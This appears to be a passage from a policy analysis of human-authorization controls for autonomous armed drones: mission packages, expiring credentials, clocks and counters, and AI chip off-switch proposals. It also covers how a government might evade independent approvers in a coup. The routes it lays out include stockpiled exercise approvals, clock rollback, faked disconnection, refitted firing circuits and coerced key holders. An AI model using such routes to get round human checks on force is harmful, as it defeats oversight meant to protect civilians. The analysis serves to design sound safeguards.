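In an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey proposed a more detailed version of the area and time fields. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and give each one a risk classification, a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time. Each type of weapon would have a certified rating. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only weapons with a higher rating could do so, and others would need direct human control.

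The drone carries the map from launch, so it needs no message to change its behaviour when it crosses a line or a time limit passes. When a cell's permission expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

Armies already do something similar with no-fire areas and with kill boxes, which are areas where pilots may attack without further coordination for a set time. Carey also compares his idea to how American warships use the Aegis defence system. Their commanders select a set of rules for different threats instead of approving each interception. He argues that one set of rules is enough for a slow, mostly defensive ship, but not for a drone that flies over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field in one trip.

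His main argument about responsibility is that an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds isn't exercising judgment. Someone who classifies a cell can take time over it, and an investigator can later find out who drew the boundary, when, and on what grounds. That is an advantage over an approval that only names a valley.

But it could create a lot of work. If the 200 km² valley is divided into cells of one square kilometre and each designation lasts six hours, officers have to make 800 decisions a day. At five minutes each, that is about 67 hours of work a day. Larger cells or longer windows would reduce the work, but larger cells would make the map cruder and longer windows would leave it out of date. Carey would welcome AI-drafted maps once AI classifies cells better than people do, as long as humans make the final decision. But an officer who accepts 800 machine-drafted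 cells with one click exercises little more judgment than the operator Carey criticizes.

Navigation error is another practical limit. Carey points out that inertial navigation, which estimates position from the weapon's own movements, keeps working under jamming. But it drifts, so he proposes not certifying a drone to operate autonomously in a cell if its position is too uncertain for that cell. A constant heading error of one degree puts a drone 3.5 kilometres off course after 200 kilometres. A margin of that radius around a single hospital would cover 38 km², nearly a fifth of the valley.

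Carey doesn't mention cryptographic signatures, so his map would need something like Campbell's package to stop a crew from editing it. Signing wouldn't stop the commander who draws the map from classifying a town he wants to attack as low-risk. His drones would then treat it as low-risk, though the false entry might help convict him later.

### Weapons, hours and area

A package can have every field filled in and still permit almost anything. One crude way to measure its breadth is to multiply the number of weapons by the hours they may attack and the area they may attack in:

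breadth = weapons × hours × area in km²

| Package | Weapons | Duration | Area | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morning in the valley | 50 | 6 hours | 200 km² | 60,000 |
| A month across a province | 5,000 | 30 days (720 hours) | 20,000 km² | 72,000,000,000 |

The larger package covers 100 times as many weapons, 120 times as many hours and 100 times as much area, which makes it 1.2 million times as broad. It still needs the same three signatures, and a secure element verifies them in the same way. If the rules require only that a human approved the use of force, both packages comply.

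The measure does not account for how many people live in the area. An area of 200 km² could be an almost empty valley or a city of 600,000 inhabitants, at 3,000 people per square kilometre. The measure also leaves out the target classes, how well the software recognizes them, and whether anyone can still cancel the approval.

The product can also hide differences between packages with the same score. Five thousand weapons that may attack for six minutes over 120 km² also score 60,000. They could do far more damage than the 50 drones in the valley, although little would change between approval and attack. If each weapon can strike only once, the number of weapons limits the total damage. Hours and area better indicate how badly the approver's information can go out of date.

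The measure is still useful as a warning. An army could require a higher authority to sign once the score passes a threshold, and a weapon could refuse a package whose score is too high for its signatures. But the secure element in one drone can't count the drones that received other packages, so a commander could stay below the threshold by dividing a large operation into small approvals. To notice this, someone would have to add up the scores of all the packages signed for the same operation.

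### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being used until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces, some of which were on allied bases. The people who held the weapon didn't normally hold the code. A pre-loaded approval is stored in the weapon, so anyone who controls the weapon also has the approval.

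Personnel could unlock the B-1 bomber's nuclear weapons before take-off, but releasing them from the aircraft still required a separate code. A drone could use the same idea. Its mission package would set the target class, area and time, but stay inactive until the drone received a secret 128-bit number. Even a very slow link can carry a number that short in about a second, so the approver could decide late without using much bandwidth. However, an enemy who blocked the number would still prevent the strike.

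A dispute about Minuteman missiles shows how an armed service might undermine its own lock. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the unlock codes set to all zeros until 1977. He said the command worried less about unauthorized launches than about crews lacking the code in a war. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If Blair is right, the people in charge of the codes made working locks pointless. An armed service could make the limits in a mission package just as pointless by listing every target class, the whole theatre of war and a one-year window.

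American missile submarines were exempt from such locks for decades. Like today's drone units, the Navy worried about unreliable communications, because a submerged crew that never received its code couldn't retaliate. It relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to cooperate. In 1994, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review called for coded controls on all nuclear weapon systems, including submarines, by 1997. Officials and researchers have publicly described an arrangement in which the launch order includes the combination to an onboard safe containing a key the captain needs to launch. British submarines still have no equivalent control, and they carry letters from the prime minister.

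The American change suggests that an external code is possible even with poor communications, because a combination is short enough to send over a very slow link. But the change came after the Cold War, when a failure to fire probably seemed less dangerous than before. It would probably seem more dangerous to an army in the middle of a war.

A code can also enable launches beyond the strike it was sent to authorize. Once a crew has opened the safe, it could use the same key for later launches unless another control prevents it. If many weapons share one code, sending it for a limited strike also gives crews the means to launch a larger one. A mission package has an advantage over a mechanical key because a secure element can count engagements and block any beyond the permitted number.

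The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because there are few of them, guards watch them constantly, and almost none of their codes will ever be needed. A drone unit might need hundreds of approvals a day, and the repeated inconvenience would give its crews far more reason to ask for broad approval packages and long time windows.

### Ways around a pre-loaded approval

**Approvals written too broadly.** A commander who can get a package covering whatever he might want to do has no need to break a check. The best countermeasure is for someone other than the commander to set a maximum breadth in the secure element, so that the weapon rejects any broader package. This limit would mean either fewer missions or much more paperwork. With the maximum set at the valley's score of 60,000, the month-long campaign would need 1.2 million packages, and reviewing them at five minutes each would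 take 100,000 hours. Approvers under that pressure would probably start signing without careful review, and the limit would then achieve little.

**Stockpiled approvals.** A unit that asks for 20 approvals a day and uses five will have 450 to spare after a month, unless they expire. It could use them after the approver has changed his mind, or for a domestic operation he never considered. The weapon can prevent most of this by refusing any approval signed more than, say, 12 hours before launch. But the unit then needs contact with the approver at least twice a day. An enemy who destroys the approver's office, or the cable to it, can ground every drone within 12 hours without jamming any of them.

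Anyone who can read a package file can copy it. Without the identity field, an approval for 50 drones could be used to arm 5,000. Even with that field, a crew could load the same package into the same drone after it lands, and the drone might accept it as new. Campbell's defences against such replays include counters and nonces. For a mission package, the secure element would permanently record each package's serial number and reject any package whose number it had already recorded.

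Tying each approval package to one drone makes last-minute changes harder. If a drone fails its check on the launcher, the crew can't move its package to a spare and has to ask for a new signature. The army could avoid the delay by approving some spares in advance, but this would create a small stockpile of approved drones. A drone that aborts its flight before attacking also needs a new package, unless its chip can reliably record that the drone used none of its allowance.

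**False position data.** A weapon that miscalculates its position may attack outside the permitted area while appearing to obey every limit. An enemy can broadcast false satellite navigation signals (spoofing) to make the drone calculate that it has left the area and must hold fire, or to steer it towards somebody else's troops. An insider who wants a strike outside the area would try to make the drone calculate that it is still inside, and may have access to the navigation equipment.

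The best defence is a position estimate that doesn't depend on satellites, such as one from inertial navigation combined with a camera that compares the ground with stored images. The drone should attack only if it would still be inside the area after allowing for the largest plausible error, which reduces the area where it can attack. Suppose the 200 km² zone is a square, about 14.1 kilometres on each side. With a possible error of 2 kilometres, the drone has to stay that far from every edge, which leaves 103 km², about half. With an error of 5 kilometres, 17 km² remain. An enemy could keep vehicles fairly safe by parking them near the boundary.

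**Targets wrongly matched to an approved class.** The signatures cover the words "tracked armoured vehicles", but the software classifies the objects. Suppose the valley contains 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the software matches 90% of the tanks and 1% of the civilian vehicles to the approved class. It will report 18 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles as targets. More than a third of these targets are civilian, but a strike on any of them would carry a valid approval.

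The designer can demand a closer match, preferably confirmed by a separate sensor such as a thermal camera. If the software then reports only 60% of tanks and 0.1% of civilian vehicles as targets, it will report 12 tanks and one civilian vehicle. The drones will attack six fewer tanks, and the extra sensor adds weight and raises the price. Campbell's example of a 95% confidence requirement doesn't guarantee such a result, because a classifier's stated confidence can be wrong, especially in weather or terrain it wasn't trained on. An enemy can also try to fool both sensors with heated decoys, although wasting a drone on a decoy does less harm than hitting a bus.

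## Credentials that expire

The time window in a mission package closes once, at an hour the approver picked before launch. A weapon that stays in service for weeks needs a permission the approver can extend. A time-limited credential stops working at a set time, or after a set amount of use, unless someone renews it. The approver can therefore withdraw permission by not renewing the credential.

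### How renewal works

Suppose the hypothetical drone waits at a forward base with a credential that lasts 24 hours, and the base renews it every 12. A renewal looks much like the live check before a strike, except that nobody has picked a target yet:

1. The drone's secure element sends the approver's server a request with a new nonce and signed evidence of the drone's software.
2. The verifier checks the evidence, and the approver decides whether the drone should stay in service.
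3. If so, the server signs a new credential with a higher serial number and an expiry time 24 hours ahead.
4. The secure element checks the signature, the nonce and the serial number. It records the new number and from then on rejects any credential with a lower one.
5. If no new credential arrives, the secure element honours the old one until it expires and then blocks the firing circuit.

If a weapon's credential expires on its own, nobody has to send a cancellation message that may never arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) addresses the same problem in AI chips, since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The paper proposes a deadman's switch, like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressed, so that the chip works only if it has recently received authorization.

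Expiry also changes who gains from cutting the link. A crew that rejects a ceasefire would want to block a cancellation, but if it blocks a renewal, its own weapons stop working. The enemy now has a reason to block renewals. An approver can still broadcast a cancellation. Weapons that receive it stop at once, and the others stop when their credentials run out.

A renewal can also be a one-way broadcast. Before launch, the approver picks a secret random number, applies a hash function to it 30 times and has technicians store only the final result in the weapon. Each day the approver broadcasts the value one step earlier in the chain. The weapon hashes that value once, checks that the result matches the stored one, and extends its permission by a day. If it misses three broadcasts, it hashes the next value four times. Nobody else can work out tomorrow's value, because that would require running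 the hash function backwards. The cryptographer Silvio Micali proposed this method for public-key certificates in the 1990s.

A 128-bit value is short enough to send over a very slow link, but the approver needs a separate chain for each weapon it might want to stop individually. At 100 bits per second, renewing 50 drones would take 64 seconds, and the approver would learn nothing about the software the drones were running.

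### How long weapons work after renewals stop

Let L be the lifetime of a credential and r the time between renewals, with r no longer than L. Suppose the approvers stop renewing at a time s after the last renewal. The next renewal would have come at r, so s lies between 0 and r. The credential runs for L from the last renewal, which leaves L − s. The weapon therefore keeps working for a time between two limits:

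L − r ≤ time left ≤ L

It works longest if the approvers stop just after a renewal, and shortest if they stop just before the next one.

Weapons with a 30-day credential renewed daily keep working for 29 to 30 days after losing contact. With a 24-hour credential renewed every 12 hours, they keep working for 12 to 24 hours. If an army loses contact with 120 drones that use the 24-hour credential, and their renewals were spread evenly over the day, none stops in the first 12 hours. About ten then stop every hour until the last one stops after a full day.

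A credential's lifetime matters far more than its renewal interval. The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 lasted three days. If every approver had refused to renew from the first hour, weapons with a 30-day credential, even if renewed daily until then, would have stayed usable throughout, while weapons on the 24-hour credential would all have stopped within a day.

More frequent renewals let weapons keep working longer after approval ends. If the base renews a 24-hour credential every hour instead of every 12 hours, the shortest time left on it rises from 12 hours to 23. But the approver also gets more chances to notice altered software or a missing drone, since each renewal can include an attestation check.

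The result assumes that nobody has signed renewals in advance. If a unit holds seven one-day credentials for the coming week, L is effectively a week. Units will ask for such a reserve whenever they expect communications trouble.

### What a short lifetime costs

The same limits apply when jamming stops the renewals, because the secure element can detect only that no renewal has arrived, not why. A drone with the 24-hour credential keeps working through any outage shorter than 12 hours but stops working during any outage longer than 24 hours. If the army shortens the time a weapon works without consent, it also shortens the time the weapon works under jamming.

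To see how often this would disable weapons, suppose that outages last 12 hours on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that an outage lasts longer than t hours is then

P(outage > t) = e^(−t/12)

So 13.5% of outages would outlast 24 hours, and 0.25% would outlast 72. The distribution and the mean are illustrative and don't come from measured outages.

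A weapon rarely has its full lifetime left when an outage begins, so more outages will disable it than those figures suggest. If outages begin at random moments between renewals, and the weapon renews as soon as the link returns, the share that disable it is

(m/r) × e^(−L/m) × (e^(r/m) − 1)

where m is the average outage.

| Lifetime | Renewed every | Time left after approvers stop | Outages that disable the weapon |
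|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 23% |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | 14% |
| 72 hours | 12 hours | 60 to 72 hours | 0.4% |
| 30 days | 24 hours | 29 to 30 days | Practically none |

A commander who looks only at the last column will ask for credentials that last 72 hours, but a legislature worried about a coup will look at the third column and may find that too long.

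Actual outages won't be this random, because an enemy who learns that credentials last 24 hours has a reason to jam the base for 25. A single long outage could then disable every drone in the area on the same day, probably just before an attack.

The simplest protection is a second route for renewals. For AI chips, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even physically transported storage devices as an emergency channel. An army could do this fairly easily. A courier who can bring a memory stick of signed credentials to a base in six hours can keep its drones working through weeks of jamming. If each credential has to include the drone's nonce, the courier must first collect the nonces, so each renewal requires a 12-hour round trip. That only just fits a 24-hour credential renewed every 12 hours.

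Credentials for weapons with short flights can have much shorter lifetimes. The Hornet flies for at most two hours, so the launcher could load a three-hour credential just before take-off, and jamming during the flight would not affect it. The launcher still needs contact with the approver, but it can use a buried cable. It should also block the launch of any drone whose credential would expire before the drone reaches its target.

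### Campbell's shrinking permissions

With a single expiry time, a weapon goes from full permission to none in an instant. Campbell proposes a gradual version called Authority Decay, in which a machine loses permissions in steps the longer it stays out of contact. If t is the time since the last successful verification, its authority is

A(t) = full, if 0 ≤ t < 24 hours
A(t) = reduced, if 24 ≤ t < 48 hours
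A(t) = minimal, if 48 ≤ t < 72 hours
A(t) = essential, if t ≥ 72 hours

Each level permits only part of what the level before it permitted.

| Level | What the machine may do | What it may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything approved before the mission | Nothing is lost yet |
| Reduced | Sense, classify and report | Recommend attacks |
| Minimal | Sense passively and report its status | Classify or target |
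| Essential | Protect itself and send a beacon | Anything that is part of the mission |

Campbell uses time out of contact as a proxy for accumulated risk, because the longer a machine is away, the more likely it is that an enemy has captured it or that the situation has changed. This is generally reasonable, but he has no test data showing that the risk becomes unacceptable after 24 hours rather than six. The thresholds are design choices, and he lets each mission set its own.

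With these thresholds, the schedule would not affect most drones. The surveillance drones in his example fly for 8 to 12 hours, so they land with full authority, and a Hornet hits its target or runs out of power long before the first threshold. His ground sensors, however, are supposed to detect vehicles for 30 days, with communication gaps of days to weeks. Unless a short contact gets through every three days, the schedule would leave them sending only a beacon.

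A designer would have to fit the steps to the weapon. After five minutes without contact, a drone with a two-hour flight might lose permission to search for new targets. After twenty minutes, it might also lose permission to attack a target it had already found. These numbers are as arbitrary as Campbell's, but they would take effect during the flight.

The machine never gains a permission under this schedule, so the most a commander can do by faking a disconnection is avoid a cancellation. That could still give him a day of full authority after the approver has decided to withdraw it.

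Campbell also lets neighbouring machines vouch for each other, which keeps his rating of trust in a machine's identity at its highest level for 48 hours instead of 24. Because machines could vouch falsely, he requires a minimum number of them to agree. Like any vote among neighbouring weapons, this doesn't restrain a commander who controls the software in all of them.

### Clocks

The secure element can enforce an expiry time only if it has a clock that keeps running and that nobody else can set. Ordinary inaccuracy hardly matters. Over thirty days, a clock that is off by one part per million drifts by 2.6 seconds, and a cheap crystal that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by 52 seconds. Deliberate changes are a much bigger concern, because a person who can set the clock back can add days to a credential's life.

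**Rollback.** Setting a clock back makes an expired credential valid again. Campbell considers this the main vulnerability of his schedule. His defences are a clock that detects physical interference, a protected counter, and comparison with the clocks of neighbouring machines. The mission package also contains a signed start time, so a clock that shows any earlier time has been changed or has failed. This check can't detect a clock that is set back to a time after the start, such as from Thursday to Tuesday on a drone that took off on Monday.

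All these defences depend on the clock and counter being inside tamper-resistant hardware. Campbell says a platform without such hardware shouldn't rely on the schedule for important decisions. It should start with minimal authority and require human approval for anything serious.

Many clocks restart at a fixed date, often 1 January 1970, after their battery fails. A simple expiry check would then treat a credential that expires in 2026 as valid for more than 50 years. Campbell requires the machine to treat the impossible date as a sign of tampering and drop to no authority. A cheap battery can then disable an expensive weapon by going flat, so the army has to test and replace these batteries on a schedule.

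A clock that stops and later resumes is harder to detect than one that resets, because the date still looks plausible. If a drone spends a week in storage with its clock stopped, its credential lasts a week longer than the approver intended. The secure element can avoid this by discarding the credential whenever the clock loses power. This works only if the secure element can reliably detect the loss, and a brief power failure in flight would end the mission.

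**False satellite time.** Satellite navigation signals include the time, and a weapon could use them to correct its clock. An enemy who broadcasts a false signal could move the clock forward, so that credentials expire early on every such weapon within range. Somebody on the weapon's own side who wanted a credential to last longer would prefer to move the clock backward. Encrypted military signals are harder to fake, but an attacker can still record a genuine signal and retransmit it late.

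The secure element can limit the damage from a false time signal by accepting only corrections that normal drift could explain. A clock that drifts by one part per million is off by a few seconds after 30 days, so a false signal could shift the expiry time only by that much, which is harmless. This assumes that the designer knows the clock's worst drift and that nobody can heat, cool or replace the crystal to exceed it. A weapon with such a clock barely needs satellite time to check whether a credential has expired.

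A weapon without a clock could count periods from an approver's broadcasts, which would work like the epoch identifiers used in attestation. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who can alter such messages could freeze time for every participant. Blocking the broadcasts is also more dangerous here than in attestation, where it only makes evidence look stale. A weapon that receives no broadcasts stops counting periods, so its credential never expires. Expiry therefore has to depend on something inside the weapon that advances without any message.

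### Counters and limits on use

A monotonic counter is a number that the hardware can raise but never lower. Chips can implement one with fuses, which are tiny links that an electrical pulse changes permanently. The secure element can use counters to record the highest credential number it has accepted and the latest time it has read from the clock. After a restart, it rejects any credential with a lower number and any clock reading with an earlier time.

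The software that enforces expiry also needs a counter that records the lowest version a chip may run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) explains that older software still has a valid signature from its manufacturer, so a chip that checked only signatures would run a version from before the restriction existed. Somebody has to raise the counter after each update, because a chip can keep running a flawed version until its counter is raised past that version.

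Ordinary memory can't replace the counter. Someone could copy its contents, use a credential, and then restore the copy, leaving the chip with no record of the use. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old record also has a valid signature. Petrie's 2025 design assumes that the chip has permanent memory that outsiders can't rewrite, but existing AI chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. Daily licences for five years need about 2,000 bits in this design. A weapon whose credential is renewed every 12 hours would need about 3,650 over the same period if each renewal used one bit.

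A credential can also expire after a set amount of use instead of a set time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licences for AI chips as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. Once that is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. These licences are meant to make stolen or smuggled chips useless and to let regulators halt dangerous AI development.

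Petrie's 2024 design measures use in clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. His sample licence allows one particular chip 10¹⁵ cycles, or about 7.7 days of running time at 1.5 billion cycles per second. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and the licence number, then adds the allowance to a meter that counts down. Any unused allowance is lost when the power goes off, because saving it would require secure, rewritable memory. The 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits, each with its own meter. Each circuit also does a small part of the chip's normal work, so an attacker would have to bypass most of them without breaking the chip.

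Both are proposals for data centres, and no weapon uses them. A limit on use is attractive for a weapon because it does not depend on the date, so rolling back the clock or faking satellite time does not affect it. It assumes that every use passes through the meter and that nobody can interfere with the count. Petrie suggests keeping several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their counts differ.

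But a limit on use protects people much better from AI chips than from weapons. Training a dangerous AI model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, so a modest allowance runs out long before the model is finished. A drone can kill people with an allowance of just one strike. That allowance also doesn't expire with time, so the drone could still use it after three years in a warehouse.

Licences for computation are also easier to stockpile than credentials with an expiry date, because a chip owner can save them up and use them after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie proposes requiring signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before it gets another. For a weapon, it would be simpler to limit both use and time, for example to one strike within the next 24 hours, and have the credential expire when either limit is reached.

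### Mines that stop working on their own

Some weapons were legally required to expire long before anyone could implement expiry with cryptography. A 1907 Hague convention, whose text the Office of the Historian publishes, forbids unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A mine that complies has a default on silence built into its mechanism, with an L of one hour and no renewals, so it needs no message to become harmless.

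The convention has been weak as law. It applies only if every country in the war has joined it, and according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The article also finds that the convention covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. It concludes that the convention still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

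On land, the main rules on expiry are in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), reproduces the text. The protocol distinguishes mines that destroy themselves from "self-deactivating" mines, which stop working because a part they need, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

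The protocol's technical annex sets limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and the back-up deactivation must ensure that no more than one in a thousand of all the mines still works after 120 days. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to self-destruct in the first 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers place by hand must meet the same limits unless they lie in a marked, guarded and fenced area. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the duty is looser and applies only "to the extent feasible".

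These mines are the best evidence that armies can accept weapons that expire while out of contact. They also show how to make a weapon expire without a trustworthy clock, because nobody can undo the draining of the battery. A designer could power a drone's firing circuit from a separate small battery that can't be recharged and that technicians activate before launch. When that battery runs out, the drone can't fire, whatever time its clock shows.

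A battery is an imprecise timer because its life depends on temperature and age, which may be why the annex sets its two limits three months apart. The method also works only if nobody opens the weapon and replaces the battery. A civilian who steps on an old mine won't do so, but a crew with a workshop could.

The mine rules have a more modest aim than an authorization check. They protect people who walk through a field after the fighting has moved on. An army loses little when a month-old mine destroys itself, but if its drones' credentials expire during a battle, it loses the use of weapons it still needs.

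### Scheduled keys and the F-35

Armies already depend on electronic credentials that expire during operations. Their encrypted radios and identification systems use secret keys that change on a schedule, often daily, so an enemy who captures a radio can use its keys only until the next change. For decades, American and allied aircraft identified themselves with an encrypted system called Mode 4, which held two codes at a time, one for the current period and one for the next.

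If a period lasts a day and the crew loads a new code at each change, the equipment works for 24 to 48 hours after the supply of codes stops, as it would with a 48-hour credential renewed daily. The second code covers a late delivery, but it also gives a captor up to an extra day of use.

So any air force is familiar with the logistics of regular renewal. But a pilot can still fly and fire without a valid identification code. The danger is that friendly air defences get no valid reply from the aircraft, as happened to the Tornado because of a fault. An authorization check would disable the weapon itself, so units are likely to resist it more strongly.

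The F-35 fighter is sometimes mentioned as a weapon that expires without contact. Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35?* (2016) reports that a squadron could operate for about 30 days without connecting to its country's central server. The server was part of the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), the network used to plan missions, track each aircraft's condition and order spare parts.

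The 30-day limit applied to storing data and keeping up maintenance, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the jet locks after that. The US Government Accountability Office warned that the failure of a central server could take the whole fleet offline, because the system had no back-up. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, the head of the F-35 programme, said there was "absolutely" no truth to the claim that losing the connection could ground the fleet. His office said that crews would at worst have to track maintenance by hand, as they do for older jets. General Ellen Pawlikowski of the Air Force compared the system to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something.

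A jet can take off without the network, but it eventually needs a part, and suppliers have to know which one. The War Zone's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that foreign buyers' jets could lose much of their capability without American support. This dependence has no exact expiry time, and changing a clock can't get around it because the jet would still need the part.

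Foreign buyers have taken even a rumoured kill switch seriously. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the programme office declared "There is no kill switch" after two American allies said they were reconsidering which fighters to buy, amid tensions with Washington. A country that exported weapons with credentials only it could renew would have an actual kill switch, and would probably lose customers to a supplier that left it out.

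## When the government that owns the weapons wants to avoid the check

A government has little power over a foreign supplier that stops renewing credentials, but it has more power over a court or legislative committee in its own country. The government that owns the weapons also runs the depots, the military radios and the police. It can prepare for months before it asks the approvers for anything.

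### Five designs and one refusal

Suppose a government holds 10,000 armed drones. Protesters fill the capital, the government orders the drones to attack them, and the independent approvers refuse. In one of the five designs below, every drone already holds a package that the approvers issued a month earlier for military exercises. The package permits attacks anywhere in the country for 90 days.

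| Design | How long the drones stay usable after the refusal | What the government must do to extend that time |
|---|---|---|
| Live check, no strikes on silence | No time, apart from strikes already approved | Force the approvers to sign, take their keys or rebuild the drones |
| 24-hour credential, renewed every 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | The same, but it can use the drones meanwhile |
| 30-day credential, renewed daily | 29 to 30 days | The same, with four weeks to do it |
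| Broad approvals issued for exercises | 60 days | Hold another exercise before the refusal, or do the same as above |
| Live check, strikes allowed on silence | As long as the drones last | Keep the link cut |

The government can evade even the last design, in which the drone requests authorization before every strike. It only has to switch off a transmitter before the refusal goes out, so that the drone appears to be disconnected.

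A 24-hour credential would end a long campaign, but it wouldn't prevent the first attack. No drone stops in the first 12 hours, and about 5,000 of the 10,000 still work after 18. If 500 crews each launch one drone every ten minutes, all 10,000 have taken off after 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the credential wouldn't stop any drones that can fly only once.

A government can easily stockpile usable approvals by requesting them for exercises. Armies train at home, so these approvals cover national territory, and approvers have little reason to be strict about training in which nobody expects to get hurt. An army could avoid the problem fairly easily by signing exercise approvals with a separate key that works only for practice munitions. The approvers would have to insist on this, because a government that wants a stockpile won't do it voluntarily.

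Even a live check that blocks strikes when no approval arrives only delays a government that can rebuild its drones. Suppose the government has secretly bought 10,000 firing circuits that need no approval, and a technician takes two hours to fit one. Two hundred technicians working ten hours a day could convert 1,000 drones a day and all 10,000 in ten days.

Arresting the approvers may be quicker. If five institutions in different cities each hold a key and a strike needs three signatures, the government has to capture three keys or coerce three of the holders. An approver who expects to be arrested could destroy his key so that nobody can force him to use it. But the army needs a procedure for issuing new keys, because otherwise losing three of them, to fires for example, would disarm it permanently. The government would then try to use that procedure.

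### How quickly coups end

How much protection a delay gives depends on how long a seizure of power takes. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) presents one of the main datasets, which includes almost three dozen coups in its last decade. On the website where they update it, they count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In another long-running list, the threshold is a month. Neither threshold measures how long the struggle lasted. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois has its own dataset, which records how each attempt ended and what type of actor started it.

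A few famous cases suggest that hours matter more than weeks in a coup, though they are not a representative sample. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Legislators voted it down about two and a half hours later, and he lifted it after about six hours. In Spain in February 1981, rebel officers held the parliament for about 18 hours. The Soviet attempt of August 1991 lasted three days. Those three failed, but successful coups can be just as quick. In Niger in July 2023, presidential guards detained the president in the morning, and soldiers announced on television that night that they had removed him.

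By that standard, the 24-hour credential expires too slowly. If the approvers had refused to renew it when Yoon declared martial law, no drone would have stopped working before he gave up. In Spain, about half would still have worked when the officers surrendered. Only the live check that blocks strikes when the drone gets no reply would have kept the drones locked throughout. A 30-day credential would have outlasted all four events, as well as the seven days that plotters must hold power for Powell and Thyne to count a coup as successful.

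The South Korean case also shows why the default matters when an institution doesn't respond. Soldiers and police tried to keep the legislators out of their own building. If drones need a vote before they can fire, keeping legislators out leaves the drones unable to fire, but if the legislature has to vote to stop them, a government can keep using them by preventing the vote.

Coups are an imperfect yardstick, however, because Powell and Thyne define a coup as an attempt to unseat "the sitting executive", so their data doesn't cover a government that attacks its own people. Such a government can often take its time. China's leaders declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square two weeks later, on the night of 3 June. If independent approvers had refused authorization when martial law was declared, drones with a 24-hour credential would have been useless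 long before that night. But two weeks would also have been enough to refit all 10,000 drones in the example.

### What the literature on AI-enabled coups asks for

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that AI developers set rules against helping with coups, including in their contracts with governments. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough military systems to seize power.

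These recommendations cover who controls the systems and how the AI behaves. They don't specify what a weapon should do when the people who share control of it can't communicate with it, but some of them would work without a communications link.

A model trained to refuse unlawful attacks can still refuse when jammed, because refusing doesn't require a connection. But it has to recognize that the attack is unlawful. A mission file might describe protesters as foreign troops in civilian clothes, and a drone circling over a square has few ways to check. The government could also install a different model and add it to the list of approved software.

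Divided command can survive jamming too. Suppose the army splits the 10,000 drones evenly among eight commands, and each drone carries only its own command's public key. A rebellious general can then approve strikes by at most 1,250 drones, whether or not they have a link. But this does little against a head of government whom all eight commanders obey, unless some of the keys belong to people outside the chain of command.

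### A live check costs less at home

In a foreign war, the enemy does much of the jamming, and if strikes require live approval, the enemy can protect its vehicles by jamming the connection. Over a peaceful capital, a drone is within range of mobile masts and military radios, and the approvers can work a few streets away, connected by a buried cable. Legitimate armed strikes there should also be extremely rare. Approvers who receive one request a year have time to read it properly, unlike a drone unit's approvers, who might face hundreds a day.

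The government may own the communications networks or be able to order their owners to switch them off. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government cut almost all of the country's internet access overnight. If a shutdown cuts off the people who approve attacks, any drone that is allowed to fire when it gets no reply can fire without their approval. The government also has military jammers, and it can use them at home and blame the jamming on foreign agents.

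The government also makes the initial decision on whether there is an emergency. Many constitutions let a government act faster and consult fewer people in a crisis, and Yoon justified martial law by citing a threat from "anti-state forces". If a drone accepts an emergency credential that the interior ministry can sign alone, the government only needs to declare an emergency, which it would do anyway. It is safer to make the ordinary approvers faster, for example by keeping a judge on duty at all hours.

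### Offline authority only outside the country

An army could therefore require live approval for every strike inside national territory, even when the weapon is jammed. Outside national territory, a jammed weapon could act on a pre-loaded approval. This is an inference from the differences between home and foreign use, not a published proposal.

If disconnected drones are authorized abroad but not at home, a general who cuts the link at home gains nothing, and the army keeps a weapon that works against a foreign enemy's jammers. A country that fights only overseas would lose almost no effectiveness in battle under this rule. But the rule doesn't protect people abroad, including the country's own exiles and anyone who lives under its occupation.

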